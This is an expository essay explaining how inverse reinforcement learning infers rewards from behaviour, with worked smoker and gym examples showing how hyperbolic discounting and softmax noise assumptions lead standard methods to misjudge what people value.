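# Why inverse reinforcement learning misreads biased people: hyperbolic discounting and prospect theory

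## How inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. For many tasks, nobody knows how to specify those numbers. People can demonstrate driving, for example, without being able to say how much a minute saved matters relative to a near miss. IRL instead infers the reward function from such demonstrations.

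*Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) introduced inverse reinforcement learning to machine learning. The observer has a record of the agent's behaviour in varied circumstances, a record of what the agent could sense, and a model of the environment, and must find the reward function the agent is optimising. Control engineers had worked on a closely related problem since the 1960s, and economists have estimated preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s with nearly the same equations (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

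Inverse reinforcement learning needs an assumption about how people's preferences lead to actions. The usual assumption is that people act optimally apart from random error. But people also make systematic errors. They overweight immediate rewards (hyperbolic discounting), and they weigh losses more heavily than equal gains and distort probabilities, as prospect theory describes.

### A decision problem with numbers

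IRL takes its setting, the Markov decision process (MDP), from reinforcement learning. An MDP consists of states, actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function $R$, and a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent with discount rate $\gamma$ weights a reward $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$.

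Suppose a smoker at home in the evening can either smoke or abstain. Smoking brings a reward of 3 at once and leads to a rough morning, which brings −5. Abstaining brings 0 and leads to a clear morning, also worth 0. The episode ends after the morning. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9 for the step from evening to morning.

The Q-value of an action, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the expected discounted total from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and behaving optimally ever after. Here

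$$Q^*(\text{evening}, \text{smoke}) = 3 + 0.9 \times (-5) = -1.5, \qquad Q^*(\text{evening}, \text{abstain}) = 0.$$

An optimal agent with these rewards does not smoke. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the Q-value of smoking would be $3 - 2.5 = 0.5$, so an agent with the same rewards would smoke. An observer who sees the person smoke therefore cannot infer the reward without knowing, or assuming, how the person discounts.

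### Three models of how wants become actions

The assumed map from a reward function to a policy is the behavioural model (some papers call it a planner). Three are standard.

The oldest assumption is optimality, which means that the demonstrator, the person whose behaviour the observer records, always takes an action with the highest Q-value. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. The set is very large, and it always includes a reward of zero everywhere, since every policy is optimal under that reward. They proposed heuristics for choosing from the set, which favour a reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

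Softmax rationality (many papers write "Boltzmann rationality") makes the better action more likely without making it certain:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}.$$

The constant $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ both actions are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the probability of choosing the better one approaches 1. With $\beta = 1$, the smoker above smokes with probability $1/(1+e^{1.5})$, about 0.18.

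Brian Ziebart's maximum causal entropy model leads to nearly the same formula. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a demonstrator who maximises discounted reward plus an entropy bonus, which is larger when probability is spread more evenly over the available actions. The solution is again a softmax. The only difference is that its Q-values account for the demonstrator's own later randomness, whereas $Q^*$ is calculated as if every later choice will be perfect. The two models are identical in the smoker's problem because it involves only one choice.

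Suppose the observer has recorded the average number of cigarettes and of rough mornings, and wants a policy that reproduces both averages. Many policies may do this, so the observer uses the principle of maximum entropy to choose the most random one, which adds no structure beyond what the data require. The algorithm starts with guessed weights for cigarettes and rough mornings, computes the resulting policy, compares its averages with the recorded ones, adjusts the weights to narrow the gap, and repeats. The final weights are the inferred reward. In maximum causal entropy, "causal" means that the entropy at each step depends only on what the agent could know at the time. Gleave and Toyer show that ordinary entropy, taken over whole histories, would make the model favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

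### One update, worked through

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the search for a single best reward. The observer begins with a prior probability for each candidate reward and multiplies it by the softmax probability of each recorded choice:

$$P(R \mid D) \;\propto\; P(R) \prod_{(s,a) \in D} P(a \mid s, R).$$

$D$ is the list of observed states and actions. Suppose the observer knows that a cigarette is worth 3 to the smoker and that $\gamma$ is 0.9, but is torn between two views of the morning after. With $\beta = 1$ they look like this:

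| Candidate | Rough morning | Q-value of smoking | Probability of smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minds the morning | −5 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Hardly minds it | −2 | 1.2 | 0.77 |

If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the probability of "hardly minds it" after one evening of smoking is $0.77/(0.77+0.18)$, or 0.81. After three evenings of smoking it is 0.99, and after two of smoking and one of abstaining it is 0.83.

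How much the observer learns depends heavily on $\beta$. If the observer had assumed a very reliable smoker, with $\beta = 5$, a single cigarette would have pushed the probability above 0.999, because such a person almost never chooses the option they value less. With $\beta$ near zero, the observer would have learned almost nothing from it.

With many evenings of data and no fixed list of candidate rewards, the observer can calculate strength of preference directly from how often the person smokes. The softmax formula turns a difference in value into odds, so the observer inverts it to recover the difference from the odds. If a person smokes on 70 evenings out of 100, the observer infers, at $\beta = 1$, that they value smoking above abstaining by $\ln(70/30)$, about 0.85. With the reward for the cigarette fixed at 3, the inferred reward for the rough morning is −2.4.

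Larger problems are harder, mostly because each new candidate reward requires recalculating the Q-values. Ramachandran and Amir explored the space of rewards by random sampling. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) instead learn a distribution over the Q-values and derive the rewards from it, which takes one step. They trained their method on raw pixels from two Atari games, which no earlier Bayesian method managed. They still use the behavioural model from 2007, which they call standard, and treat the demonstrator's actions as independent of one another once the Q-values are fixed.

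### What the noise can stand for

Strict optimality is a poor assumption for real people. If the smoker abstains on Monday and smokes on Tuesday, in what the observer has recorded as the same state, an optimal agent must value the two options exactly equally. Every reward that ranks one above the other drops to probability zero, possibly including the true one. Under softmax, or maximum causal entropy, every record has some positive probability, so one inconsistent choice can make a reward less probable but can't rule it out. Gleave and Toyer give this as the reason the entropy bonus matters for modelling humans, who often fall short of the optimum in complex tasks.

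In this model, larger mistakes are rarer. At $\beta = 1$, the smoker picks the worse option 18 per cent of the time when it is worse by 1.5, about 5 per cent when it is worse by 3, and about 0.25 per cent when it is worse by 6. Mistakes are also independent. A slip on Monday doesn't make a slip on Tuesday more likely, so the probability of ten slips in a row by the person who minds the morning is about one in 25 million. Finally, the best action is always the most probable one, whatever the value of $\beta$. If someone takes the worse of two options on most evenings, an observer who uses the model has to conclude that it was the better option.

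This describes plenty of behaviour fairly well. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists studies in which softmax models learned accurately from human demonstrations and predicted human actions. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* reports experiments in which a Bayesian method accurately recovered an agent's preferences even though the agent's policy was suboptimal for those preferences. An observer can therefore learn from imperfect behaviour, provided its model allows for that form of imperfection.

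Economists interpret the same formula as describing a person who makes no mistakes, and Rawat and Rust derive this version. Each option carries a small extra payoff that the person can see and the observer cannot. For example, a bad day at work might make tonight's cigarette worth more than usual. The person chooses the option with the highest total payoff. If the hidden payoffs follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the choices look to the observer exactly like softmax. The observer therefore can't tell from the recorded choices whether an occasional cigarette was a slip or a sensible response to a bad day, a difference that would presumably matter to someone trying to help the smoker.

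The formula also turns up in the training of chatbots. Developers show people two answers from a language model, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to the verdicts, commonly with the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparison:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}.$$

This is softmax with two options and $\beta = 1$, applied to the scores $r$ of finished answers, so it involves no planning or discounting. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) opens its chapter on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for such training, with learning rewards from preferences. In this training too, the fitted scores depend on what the developers assume about the mistakes people make when they compare answers.

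### Rewards that behaviour cannot separate

Even with a perfect model of how a person behaves and an unlimited record of their behaviour, several rewards can still fit what they do. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, and it helps to set that part aside before attributing any problem to human error.

The simple case is a change of scale. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so an optimal agent behaves the same way. A softmax agent with a fixed $\beta$ chooses the best action more often when the rewards grow, but an observer who does not know $\beta$ can learn only the product of $\beta$ and the rewards.

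Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, is less obvious. Give each state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and change the reward for every transition from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along any sequence of states, the added terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state. Each step adds $\gamma\Phi(s')$, and the next step subtracts $\Phi(s')$, discounted by one more factor of $\gamma$. The starting state's potential is the same for every policy, so the additions don't change the difference in value between any two policies. This cancellation requires exponential discounting, where each step counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the step before.

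In the smoker's problem with a reward of −5 for a rough morning, we can give that state a potential of −5 and every other state a potential of zero. The reward for smoking becomes $3 + 0.9 \times (-5) = -1.5$, and the reward in the rough morning becomes $-5 + 5 = 0$. The Q-value of smoking is still −1.5. The original smoker enjoys the cigarette and hates the morning after, while the reshaped smoker mildly dislikes the cigarette and is indifferent to the morning. Both smoke equally often at every $\beta$, so the odds between the two rewards stay at their prior value however many evenings the observer records.

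Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, state that when $\beta$ and the weight on entropy are fixed, the only changes to the reward that leave softmax and maximum-causal-entropy policies the same are potential shaping and redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing its average. Neither changes the ranking of policies, so an observer with the right behavioural model and unlimited data will infer a reward that ranks all policies as the true one does, but this is not guaranteed when the model is wrong.

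It also holds only for the environment in which the observer collected the data. Suppose someone invents a remedy that makes every morning after smoking a clear one. The original smoker, who values the cigarette at 3, now smokes. An observer who had settled on the reshaped reward, which assigns −1.5 to smoking in the evening, predicts abstinence. Rawat and Rust make the general point that rewards that fit present behaviour equally well can predict different behaviour once the consequences of actions change. Gleave and Toyer add that candidate rewards may also disagree about states the demonstrator never visited, for which the observer has no data.

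### Copying a person and learning what the person wants

How much this matters depends on what the inferred reward is for. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) distinguishes two purposes. One is imitation, where an engineer wants a machine to do a task as an expert does it, and the reward is only a means to that end. The other is to find out what someone wants, in which case the reward itself is the intended result.

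In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. If a smoker's reward is a weighted sum of things one can count, such as cigarettes and rough mornings, a machine whose policy produces as many of each, with the same timing, earns the same total whatever the weights are. The engineer therefore doesn't need to get the weights right, but the machine will smoke as much as the smoker does.

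A wrong reward can cause problems when an agent trained to copy behaviour has to act in a new situation. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A version trained only to match demonstrations failed completely, while a version trained with a method designed to extract a reward that carries over to new conditions developed a new crawling gait.

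Reproducing a person's behaviour is weak evidence that an inferred reward captures what they want. Rawat and Rust point to an estimator that fits any softmax behaviour perfectly by setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability with which the person takes it. For the person who smokes on 70 evenings in 100, that gives −0.36 for smoking, −1.20 for abstaining, and zero for both kinds of morning. A maximum-causal-entropy agent with this reward and an entropy weight of 1 also smokes on 70 evenings in 100. The reward forecasts next month's smoking as well as the record allows, but it only restates how often the person smokes. An assistant deciding whether to keep cigarettes in the house would learn nothing from it about how much the smoker minds the mornings.

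## How a hyperbolic discounter plans and why the plan changes

The standard behavioural models, from strict optimality to maximum causal entropy, assume that the demonstrator discounts exponentially, so each further day of waiting reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Psychologists have found that for people and other animals, an extra day's wait matters a great deal when the reward is near but hardly at all when it is a month away. The simplest formula with this property is hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward at delay $t$ by $1/(1+kt)$, where a larger $k$ means more impatience. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, calculate that when $k=1$, delaying a reward from now until the next step halves its value, while delaying it from step 9 to step 10 reduces its value by only an eleventh.

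### A hundred dollars, or 110 a day later

This uneven discounting can make people change their minds without learning anything new. *Time Discounting* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), a review of the evidence, describes someone who prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but also prefers 100 dollars now to 110 dollars tomorrow. The table shows how a hyperbolic discounter with $k=0.2$ per day and an exponential discounter with $\gamma=0.95$ per day value both sums as the date of the smaller payment approaches.

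| Days until the 100 dollars | Hyperbolic: value of 100 | Hyperbolic: value of 110 | Exponential: value of 100 | Exponential: value of 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14.3 | 15.3 | 21.5 | 22.4 |
| 10 | 33.3 | 34.4 | 59.9 | 62.6 |
| 5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 77.4 | 80.9 |
| 0 | 100.0 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 104.5 |

The hyperbolic discounter prefers the larger sum until five days before the smaller one arrives, then switches to the smaller one, which is called a preference reversal. The exponential discounter always values the 110 dollars at 4.5 per cent more than the 100, however far away the payments are, because each passing day multiplies both values by the same number. A less patient exponential discounter, with $\gamma$ below about 0.91, takes the 100 dollars today and would also choose it a month ahead.

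The economist Robert Strotz proved that exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals. Suppose a person weights rewards at delay $t$ by some function $D(t)$ and must choose between a reward $x$ at delay $t$ and a larger reward $y$ one step later. The person waits if

$$\frac{D(t+1)}{D(t)} > \frac{x}{y}.$$

As the date approaches, $t$ falls, but $x/y$ stays the same. If the ratio on the left differs between any two delays, we can choose a pair of rewards for which $x/y$ lies between the two values, and the person will reverse on that pair. The ratio must therefore be the same at every delay to rule out reversals for every pair. If that ratio is $\gamma$, the weights must be 1, $\gamma$, $\gamma^2$ and so on.

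Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, derived the result for a person spreading a fixed stock of consumption over time. Someone who decides in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958 will keep to that decision in 1957 only if the relative importance of the two years is the same when viewed from both dates. Strotz called this the harmony case. He thought that anyone who considers the special discount function it requires realistic needs to explain why people should have it, and he offered an explanation.

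The argument assumes that the weight on a reward depends on how far away the reward is. Weights can instead depend on the calendar date, as in Strotz's example of valuing champagne more on his birthday. This causes no reversal, because the birthday is just as special from a year away as from a day away. Exponential discounting keeps plans consistent only if the rate stays the same throughout life. Frederick and colleagues point out that a person who applies one constant rate this year and a different one next year can still abandon a plan.

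### The economists' version

The hyperbola is awkward in long calculations because its one-step factor is different at every delay. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), replaced it with the weights

$$1,\ \beta\delta,\ \beta\delta^2,\ \beta\delta^3, \dots$$

which Phelps and Pollak had introduced in 1968 to describe altruism between generations. Laibson named this form quasi-hyperbolic. The $\beta$ here is a discount parameter, usually below 1, and has nothing to do with the softmax constant of the same name. Everything that isn't immediate loses a one-off fraction, $1-\beta$, and from then on discounting is exponential.

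With $\beta=0.6$ and $\delta=0.99$, values Laibson used for a graph, 110 dollars tomorrow is worth about 65 dollars today, so the person takes the 100 dollars now. At any earlier date, $\beta$ applies to both sums and cancels out, and the person prefers the 110 dollars because a day's wait lowers its value by only 1 per cent. The preference therefore reverses only when the 100 dollars becomes available immediately, whereas with the hyperbola it reverses several days earlier.

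Economists tend to prefer this version for models with many periods, such as saving over a lifetime, because it keeps most of the convenient algebra of exponential discounting. Frederick and colleagues describe simulations in which it helps to explain why American households hold a lot of wealth before retirement and large credit-card debts at the same time. But it places all the extra impatience between now and the next period, so the modeller has to decide how long "now" lasts. The hyperbola avoids that decision for choices spread over many different delays.

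### Three ways to go to the gym

When preferences change over time, "the best plan" has no single meaning. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows this with a small decision problem. An agent can buy a gym membership, for a reward of −1, or go home, for a reward of 0, which ends the episode. After buying, the agent can exercise, for a reward of −16, or go home. If it exercises, it enjoys the benefits in the next and final step, for a reward of +30. The discount function is $1/(1+t)$, so rewards now, one step away and two steps away have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

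From the start, the value of buying, exercising and enjoying the benefits is

$$-1 + \frac{-16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = +1.$$

That beats going home at once, and it beats buying the membership and then going home, which is worth −1. Once the agent has paid, though, exercise is the immediate option and its benefits are one step away:

$$-16 + \frac{30}{2} = -1.$$

Going home is worth 0, so the agent now prefers to leave. Buying the membership brought both the effort and the benefit one step closer, but the weight of the effort doubled from 8 to 16, while that of the benefit rose only from 10 to 15.

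An optimal exponential discounter would never buy the membership and then leave. It buys and exercises if $\gamma$ is above about 0.59, and never buys if $\gamma$ is below that.

Skalse and Abate define three kinds of agent according to how they handle the conflict. A resolute agent keeps judging everything by the preferences it had at the start. It buys the membership and exercises, even though it would rather not exercise when the time comes.

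A naive agent makes the plan it currently prefers, takes the first step, and then plans again. Each time, it wrongly expects to follow the plan through. It buys the membership because it expects to exercise, but then goes home instead. By its initial preferences, this is the worst of the possible outcomes.

A sophisticated agent correctly predicts its later choices and plans around them. Reasoning backwards, it sees that it would go home after buying and so would have paid 1 for nothing. It therefore goes home straight away. Economists often describe this as a game between successive selves, each in control for one period, and Laibson analysed his savers this way.

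The sophisticated agent would also welcome a way to restrict its own later choices, which Strotz called precommitment. Suppose a friend offers to collect a penalty of 2 if the agent buys the membership and then skips the exercise. Once the agent had bought the membership, leaving would be worth −2 and exercising −1, so it would exercise. At the start, the offer raises the value of the outcome from 0 to +1, so the agent would pay up to 1 for it. The naive agent would pay nothing, since it already expects to exercise.

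Skalse and Abate prove that all three definitions reduce to ordinary optimality under exponential discounting. Under other kinds of discounting, a resolute agent may also need to know the time. Suppose an agent with the hyperbolic preferences in the table could be offered 100 dollars now or 110 tomorrow on either day 0 or day 30. A resolute agent judges both offers from day 0, so it takes the 100 on day 0 but waits for the 110 on day 30, although the offers are identical. Moghimi and colleagues use "time-consistent" for an agent that maximises the value of a plan as judged at time zero, which is a resolute agent.

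People probably fall somewhere between naive and sophisticated. Frederick and colleagues cite a model by O'Donoghue and Rabin in which a person knows they lack self-control but underestimates how much. Even slight naivety can cause severe procrastination, which complete sophistication rules out. For example, someone may never spend half an hour straightening the garage shelves because they keep planning to spend a whole day clearing out the garage.

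### The evidence that people discount this way

The best-known evidence comes from asking people about money. In 1981 Richard Thaler asked people how much they would need to receive in a month, a year or ten years for it to be as attractive as getting 15 dollars now. The median answers were 20, 50 and 100 dollars. Frederick and colleagues convert these into average annual discount rates of 345 per cent over the month, 120 per cent over the year and 19 per cent over the decade. An exponential discounter would have the same rate for all three delays.

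These answers don't fit the simple hyperbola well either. The answer for one month implies a $k$ of 4 per year, and the answer for ten years implies about 0.6. Preferring 100 dollars now to 110 tomorrow requires a $k$ of more than 36 per year, which is far more impatience than Thaler's median answers suggest. Still, hyperbolas fit data of this kind better than exponentials did in each of the four studies that Frederick and colleagues list. Loewenstein and Prelec proposed a hyperbola with a second parameter, which lets the curve take more shapes.

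Experimenters have also observed preference reversals directly, in both people and pigeons. But the human experiments that Frederick and colleagues cite measured both preferences at the same sitting. Subjects said what they would choose today and what they would choose for a month's time. The experimenters did not bring them back a month later to see whether they changed their minds. Predicting that they would requires assuming that the same discount function will still apply then. Anyone inferring preferences from a record of behaviour mainly needs to know what people do on that later date, which these experiments did not measure.

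People's attempts to commit themselves are better evidence that they expect to change their minds. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch studied executive-education students at MIT who had to write three short papers. The instructor gave one group evenly spaced deadlines and let the others set their own. Both groups faced a penalty of 1 per cent for each day late. Students who set their own deadlines could have put all three at the end of the term and lost nothing, but many chose earlier ones. Few spaced them evenly, and those who didn't did worse in the course than students with evenly spaced deadlines. This is roughly what we would expect from people who know they have a self-control problem but underestimate it.

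There is more dispute about whether the discount rate declines with delay. Frederick and colleagues compared estimates from many studies and found lower discount rates in studies with longer horizons. When they left out studies with horizons of a year or less, the correlation between horizon and discount factor was almost exactly zero. So the decline may be confined to the first year or so, which would fit Laibson's version better than a hyperbola, in which the rate keeps falling for decades.

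Daniel Read offered another explanation for the decline. He measured discounting over a period of 24 months and over each of the three eight-month intervals within it. A hyperbolic discounter should be most impatient in the first interval, but the rates in the three intervals were about equal. People also discounted more over the three intervals combined than over the 24 months as a single delay. Read concluded that people discount more in total when a delay is divided into shorter intervals. Short delays would then produce high annual rates whether they began now or later, which could account for the pattern in Thaler's data.

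Discount rates also depend on the amount at stake and how the experimenter frames the choice. On average, Thaler's respondents were indifferent between 15 dollars now and 60 in a year, and between 3,000 now and 4,000 in a year, which implies annual discount rates of 139 per cent for the small sum and 29 per cent for the large one. In a study by Loewenstein, people who expected a video recorder in a year would pay an average of 54 dollars to get it now, while those who expected it now wanted 126 dollars to wait a year. No single discount function, hyperbolic or otherwise, can produce both answers. *Money Earlier or Later* (Ericson, White and colleagues, 2015) found that simple rules that compare options by absolute and percentage differences predicted choices between earlier and later payments better than discounting models did. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues,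 2020), a review of the same type of experiment, concludes that these choices depend partly on factors other than time preference.

Even a real reversal need not come from discounting. Frederick and colleagues note that a nearby reward can set off hunger or craving, which changes what the person wants rather than how they weigh time. Gul and Pesendorfer, building on their earlier analysis of self-control, set out to explain the same experiments with preferences that stay consistent over time. The evidence supports the claim that many choices show extra impatience about the immediate future. It gives much weaker support to any one explanation of that impatience, or to a single discount curve that a researcher could safely assume for everybody.

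### Patient people who cannot see far ahead

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) offers an explanation that doesn't require impatience. It describes an agent who cares about every date equally but has to estimate how good or bad future events will be. When the agent imagines an event, it gets a signal $s$ equal to the event's true value plus random noise. The further off the event is, the noisier the signal. The agent also knows that the values of events of this type average $\mu$, with variance $\sigma_u^2$.

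A sensible agent gives less weight to a noisier signal and stays closer to the average. If the variance of the noise is $\sigma_\varepsilon^2 t$, growing in proportion to the delay $t$, Bayes' rule gives the estimate

$$\mu + \frac{1}{1+\alpha t}\,(s-\mu), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_u^2}.$$

Because the signals are right on average, the average estimate of an event with true value $u$ is $u/(1+\alpha t)$ when $\mu$ is zero. This is hyperbolic discounting with $\alpha$ in place of $k$. The exact hyperbola depends on noise that grows in proportion to delay, but discount rates also decline under many other patterns of noise. The model would produce exponential discounting only if the noise variance grew exponentially, an assumption Gabaix and Laibson call heroic.

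Their example is a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Swerving has a disutility of 2 and hitting this pothole has a disutility of 4, but most potholes are minor, with a mean disutility of 1 and a variance of 1. At this distance, the noise in the driver's view has a variance of 9, so the driver gives what they see a weight of one tenth. On average, the driver estimates the disutility of hitting it at $1 + 0.1 \times 3 = 1.3$, which is less than 2, so they don't swerve, and they hit the pothole. The driver cared about the damage all along and made a reasonable decision given what they could see.

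Such agents also reverse their preferences. When two rewards are both far away, the agent shrinks both estimates by nearly the same proportion and usually chooses the larger. When the smaller one is immediately available, the agent can estimate its value accurately, but its estimate of the larger one is still noisy and shrunken. The agent changes its choice because it has learned something in the meantime, not because of a lapse, so it would never pay to prevent the change. A naive hyperbolic discounter wouldn't pay either, which makes the two hard to tell apart. Gabaix and Laibson think this unwillingness to pay fits the scarcity of products that people buy purely to commit themselves, and they note that most experiments find little or no willingness to pay for commitment. The students who set their own deadlines are harder to explain with this model.

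Better foresight should make these agents more patient, and several findings are consistent with this. People with higher IQ scores tend to have lower measured discount rates. Monkeys given an abstract choice on a screen behaved as if they discounted rewards by 10 per cent per second, but showed very little discounting when the same trade-off took the form of foraging. In an earlier version of *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2017) also cite an experiment in which people divided a task between now and later. Those who had an hour to think about it first had discount rates 16 percentage points lower. An hour's thought shouldn't change a fixed preference for earlier rewards. Gabaix and Laibson accept that true impatience and present bias exist alongside poor foresight, so a given person may have some of each.

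They also imagine a social scientist who fits a standard model of discounting to these agents' recorded choices. Given enough suitable data, the scientist recovers a hyperbolic discount function and the agents' true utilities, up to scale and zero point. The scientist's only mistake is to treat the discount function as a preference. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm with hyperbolic discounting built in could make the same mistake. An assistant relying on that algorithm might let the driver hit the pothole because it infers that the driver gives little weight to the future, even though a warning would have been enough to make the driver swerve.

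## What standard inference concludes about the smoker

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a person who smokes every day, regrets smoking and wishes to quit. A record of this person's choices shows the smoking but not the wish to quit. Evans and colleagues warn that a model can predict such a person well and still fail to identify what they value, because it treats systematic errors as random.

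Most IRL still assumes that people are approximately optimal. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) call this assumption "a big limitation" in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, because people are often still learning the task. Rawat and Rust note that people cannot be perfect optimisers, since a chess program can beat every human, but they find relatively little work on inferring rewards from people who behave suboptimally.

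### An invented smoker

An example shows where the inference goes wrong. Suppose a cigarette brings a reward of 4 immediately and −10 two days later, while abstaining brings 0. (Real cigarettes do most of their harm over decades, but two days keeps the arithmetic short.) The smoker discounts hyperbolically with $k=1$, so the weights for today and the next three days are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The cigarette's value therefore depends on when the smoker considers it.

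| Point of view | Value of smoking |
|---|---|
| At the moment of choice | $4 - 10/3 = +0.67$ |
| One day earlier | $4/2 - 10/4 = -0.5$ |
| Without discounting | $4 - 10 = -6$ |

Every day the smoker prefers to smoke today but not tomorrow. The preference switches from not smoking to smoking about eight hours before the cigarette. Because smoking today doesn't change tomorrow's options, naive and sophisticated smokers behave identically here.

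Suppose the smoker also makes random slips, following the softmax formula with $\beta = 4$. The probability of smoking on a given day is then $1/(1+e^{-4 \times 0.67})$, or about 0.94.

Now an observer records 94 cigarettes in 100 days and applies the standard model in the form Evans and colleagues give it: softmax choice, full knowledge and no discounting. To be generous, let the observer know that $\beta$ is 4. Turning the odds back into a difference in value gives

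$$\frac{1}{4}\ln\frac{94}{6} \approx +0.69.$$

The observer concludes that the smoker mildly likes smoking, all things considered. But smoking has a net value of −6 when the smoker's own rewards are added up without discounting, and −0.5 even as the smoker judges it the day before.

If the observer knows that the pleasure is worth 4, it underestimates the harm, inferring −3.3 instead of −10. The inferred harm is one third of its true size because the smoker gives a reward two days away one third of its full weight. An assistant using these inferred rewards would not give up 4 units of reward to prevent the harm, although preventing it is worth 10.

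### Why random error cannot explain a majority of bad choices

The observer cannot explain the smoker's behavior by assuming that he dislikes smoking and makes many mistakes, because softmax always gives the better option the higher probability. If smoking is worth $v$ more than abstaining, its probability is $1/(1+e^{-\beta v})$, which is below one half whenever $v$ is negative and $\beta$ is positive. At $\beta = 4$, someone for whom a cigarette is worth −6 would smoke about once in 26 billion days. Lowering $\beta$ raises the probability only toward one half, so no positive $\beta$ predicts that a person who dislikes smoking will smoke on 94 days in 100.

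Adding more options doesn't help, because the better option is still more likely than smoking, so smoking can't be chosen more than half the time. The same is true of any other noise that leaves the better option more likely. To produce this record, the errors would have to favour smoking day after day, and in the softmax formula a constant bias towards an action is indistinguishable from a reward for it.

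*Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) applies the inference to a related case. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working gives her a reward of −1, finishing brings an unknown reward, and each day's delay reduces that unknown reward very slightly. A fully rational Alice would do the task on the first day or never. The simulated Alice waits until the last possible day.

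Their observer assumes an optimal agent with an unknown amount of softmax noise. After six days of waiting, the observer is very confident that the task's reward is too small for Alice to justify the work. When she finishes the task on the last day, the estimate returns to roughly where it was before the first observation, because the only remaining explanation is that Alice acts almost at random. Allowing for more noise corrects the confident mistake, but the observer ends up learning almost nothing about her preferences from the nine days. The smoker's record contains no similar action that would lower the observer's confidence.

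### More days make the error firmer

With ordinary sampling error, one would simply collect more data. Here that makes things worse. Compare the best version of "likes smoking", which gives each cigarette a probability of 0.94, with the best version of "doesn't like smoking", which is the coin toss. After 100 days the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{0.94^{94} \times 0.06^{6}}{0.5^{100}} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{20}.$$

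Each cigarette multiplies the odds in favour of "likes smoking" by 1.88, and each day of abstaining multiplies them by 0.12. Averaged over the record, the odds grow by a factor of about 1.6 per day. An observer who began with odds of a billion to one against the smoker liking cigarettes would still end with odds of more than a hundred billion to one in favour. After 200 days at the same rate, the likelihood ratio would be about $10^{40}$.

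The factor of 1.6 comes from a general measure of how badly a model fits, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the person really takes action $a$ with probability $p(a)$ and the model gives it probability $q(a)$, the divergence is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. With each new observation, the model with the smaller divergence gains on the other by a constant factor on average, whether or not either model is true. For the smoker's frequencies, the divergence is zero for the best "likes smoking" model and 0.47 for the coin toss, so the "likes smoking" model gains by an average factor of $e^{0.47}$, or 1.6, per observation.

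Kleijn and van der Vaart proved a much more general version in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006). If the observer's candidates don't include the true process, the observer's probability concentrates around the candidates with the smallest divergence from it. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, show with examples that a prior giving some weight to models near the closest one does not guarantee this. For the smoker, the law of large numbers is enough because the list of candidate rewards is short and the daily choices are independent.

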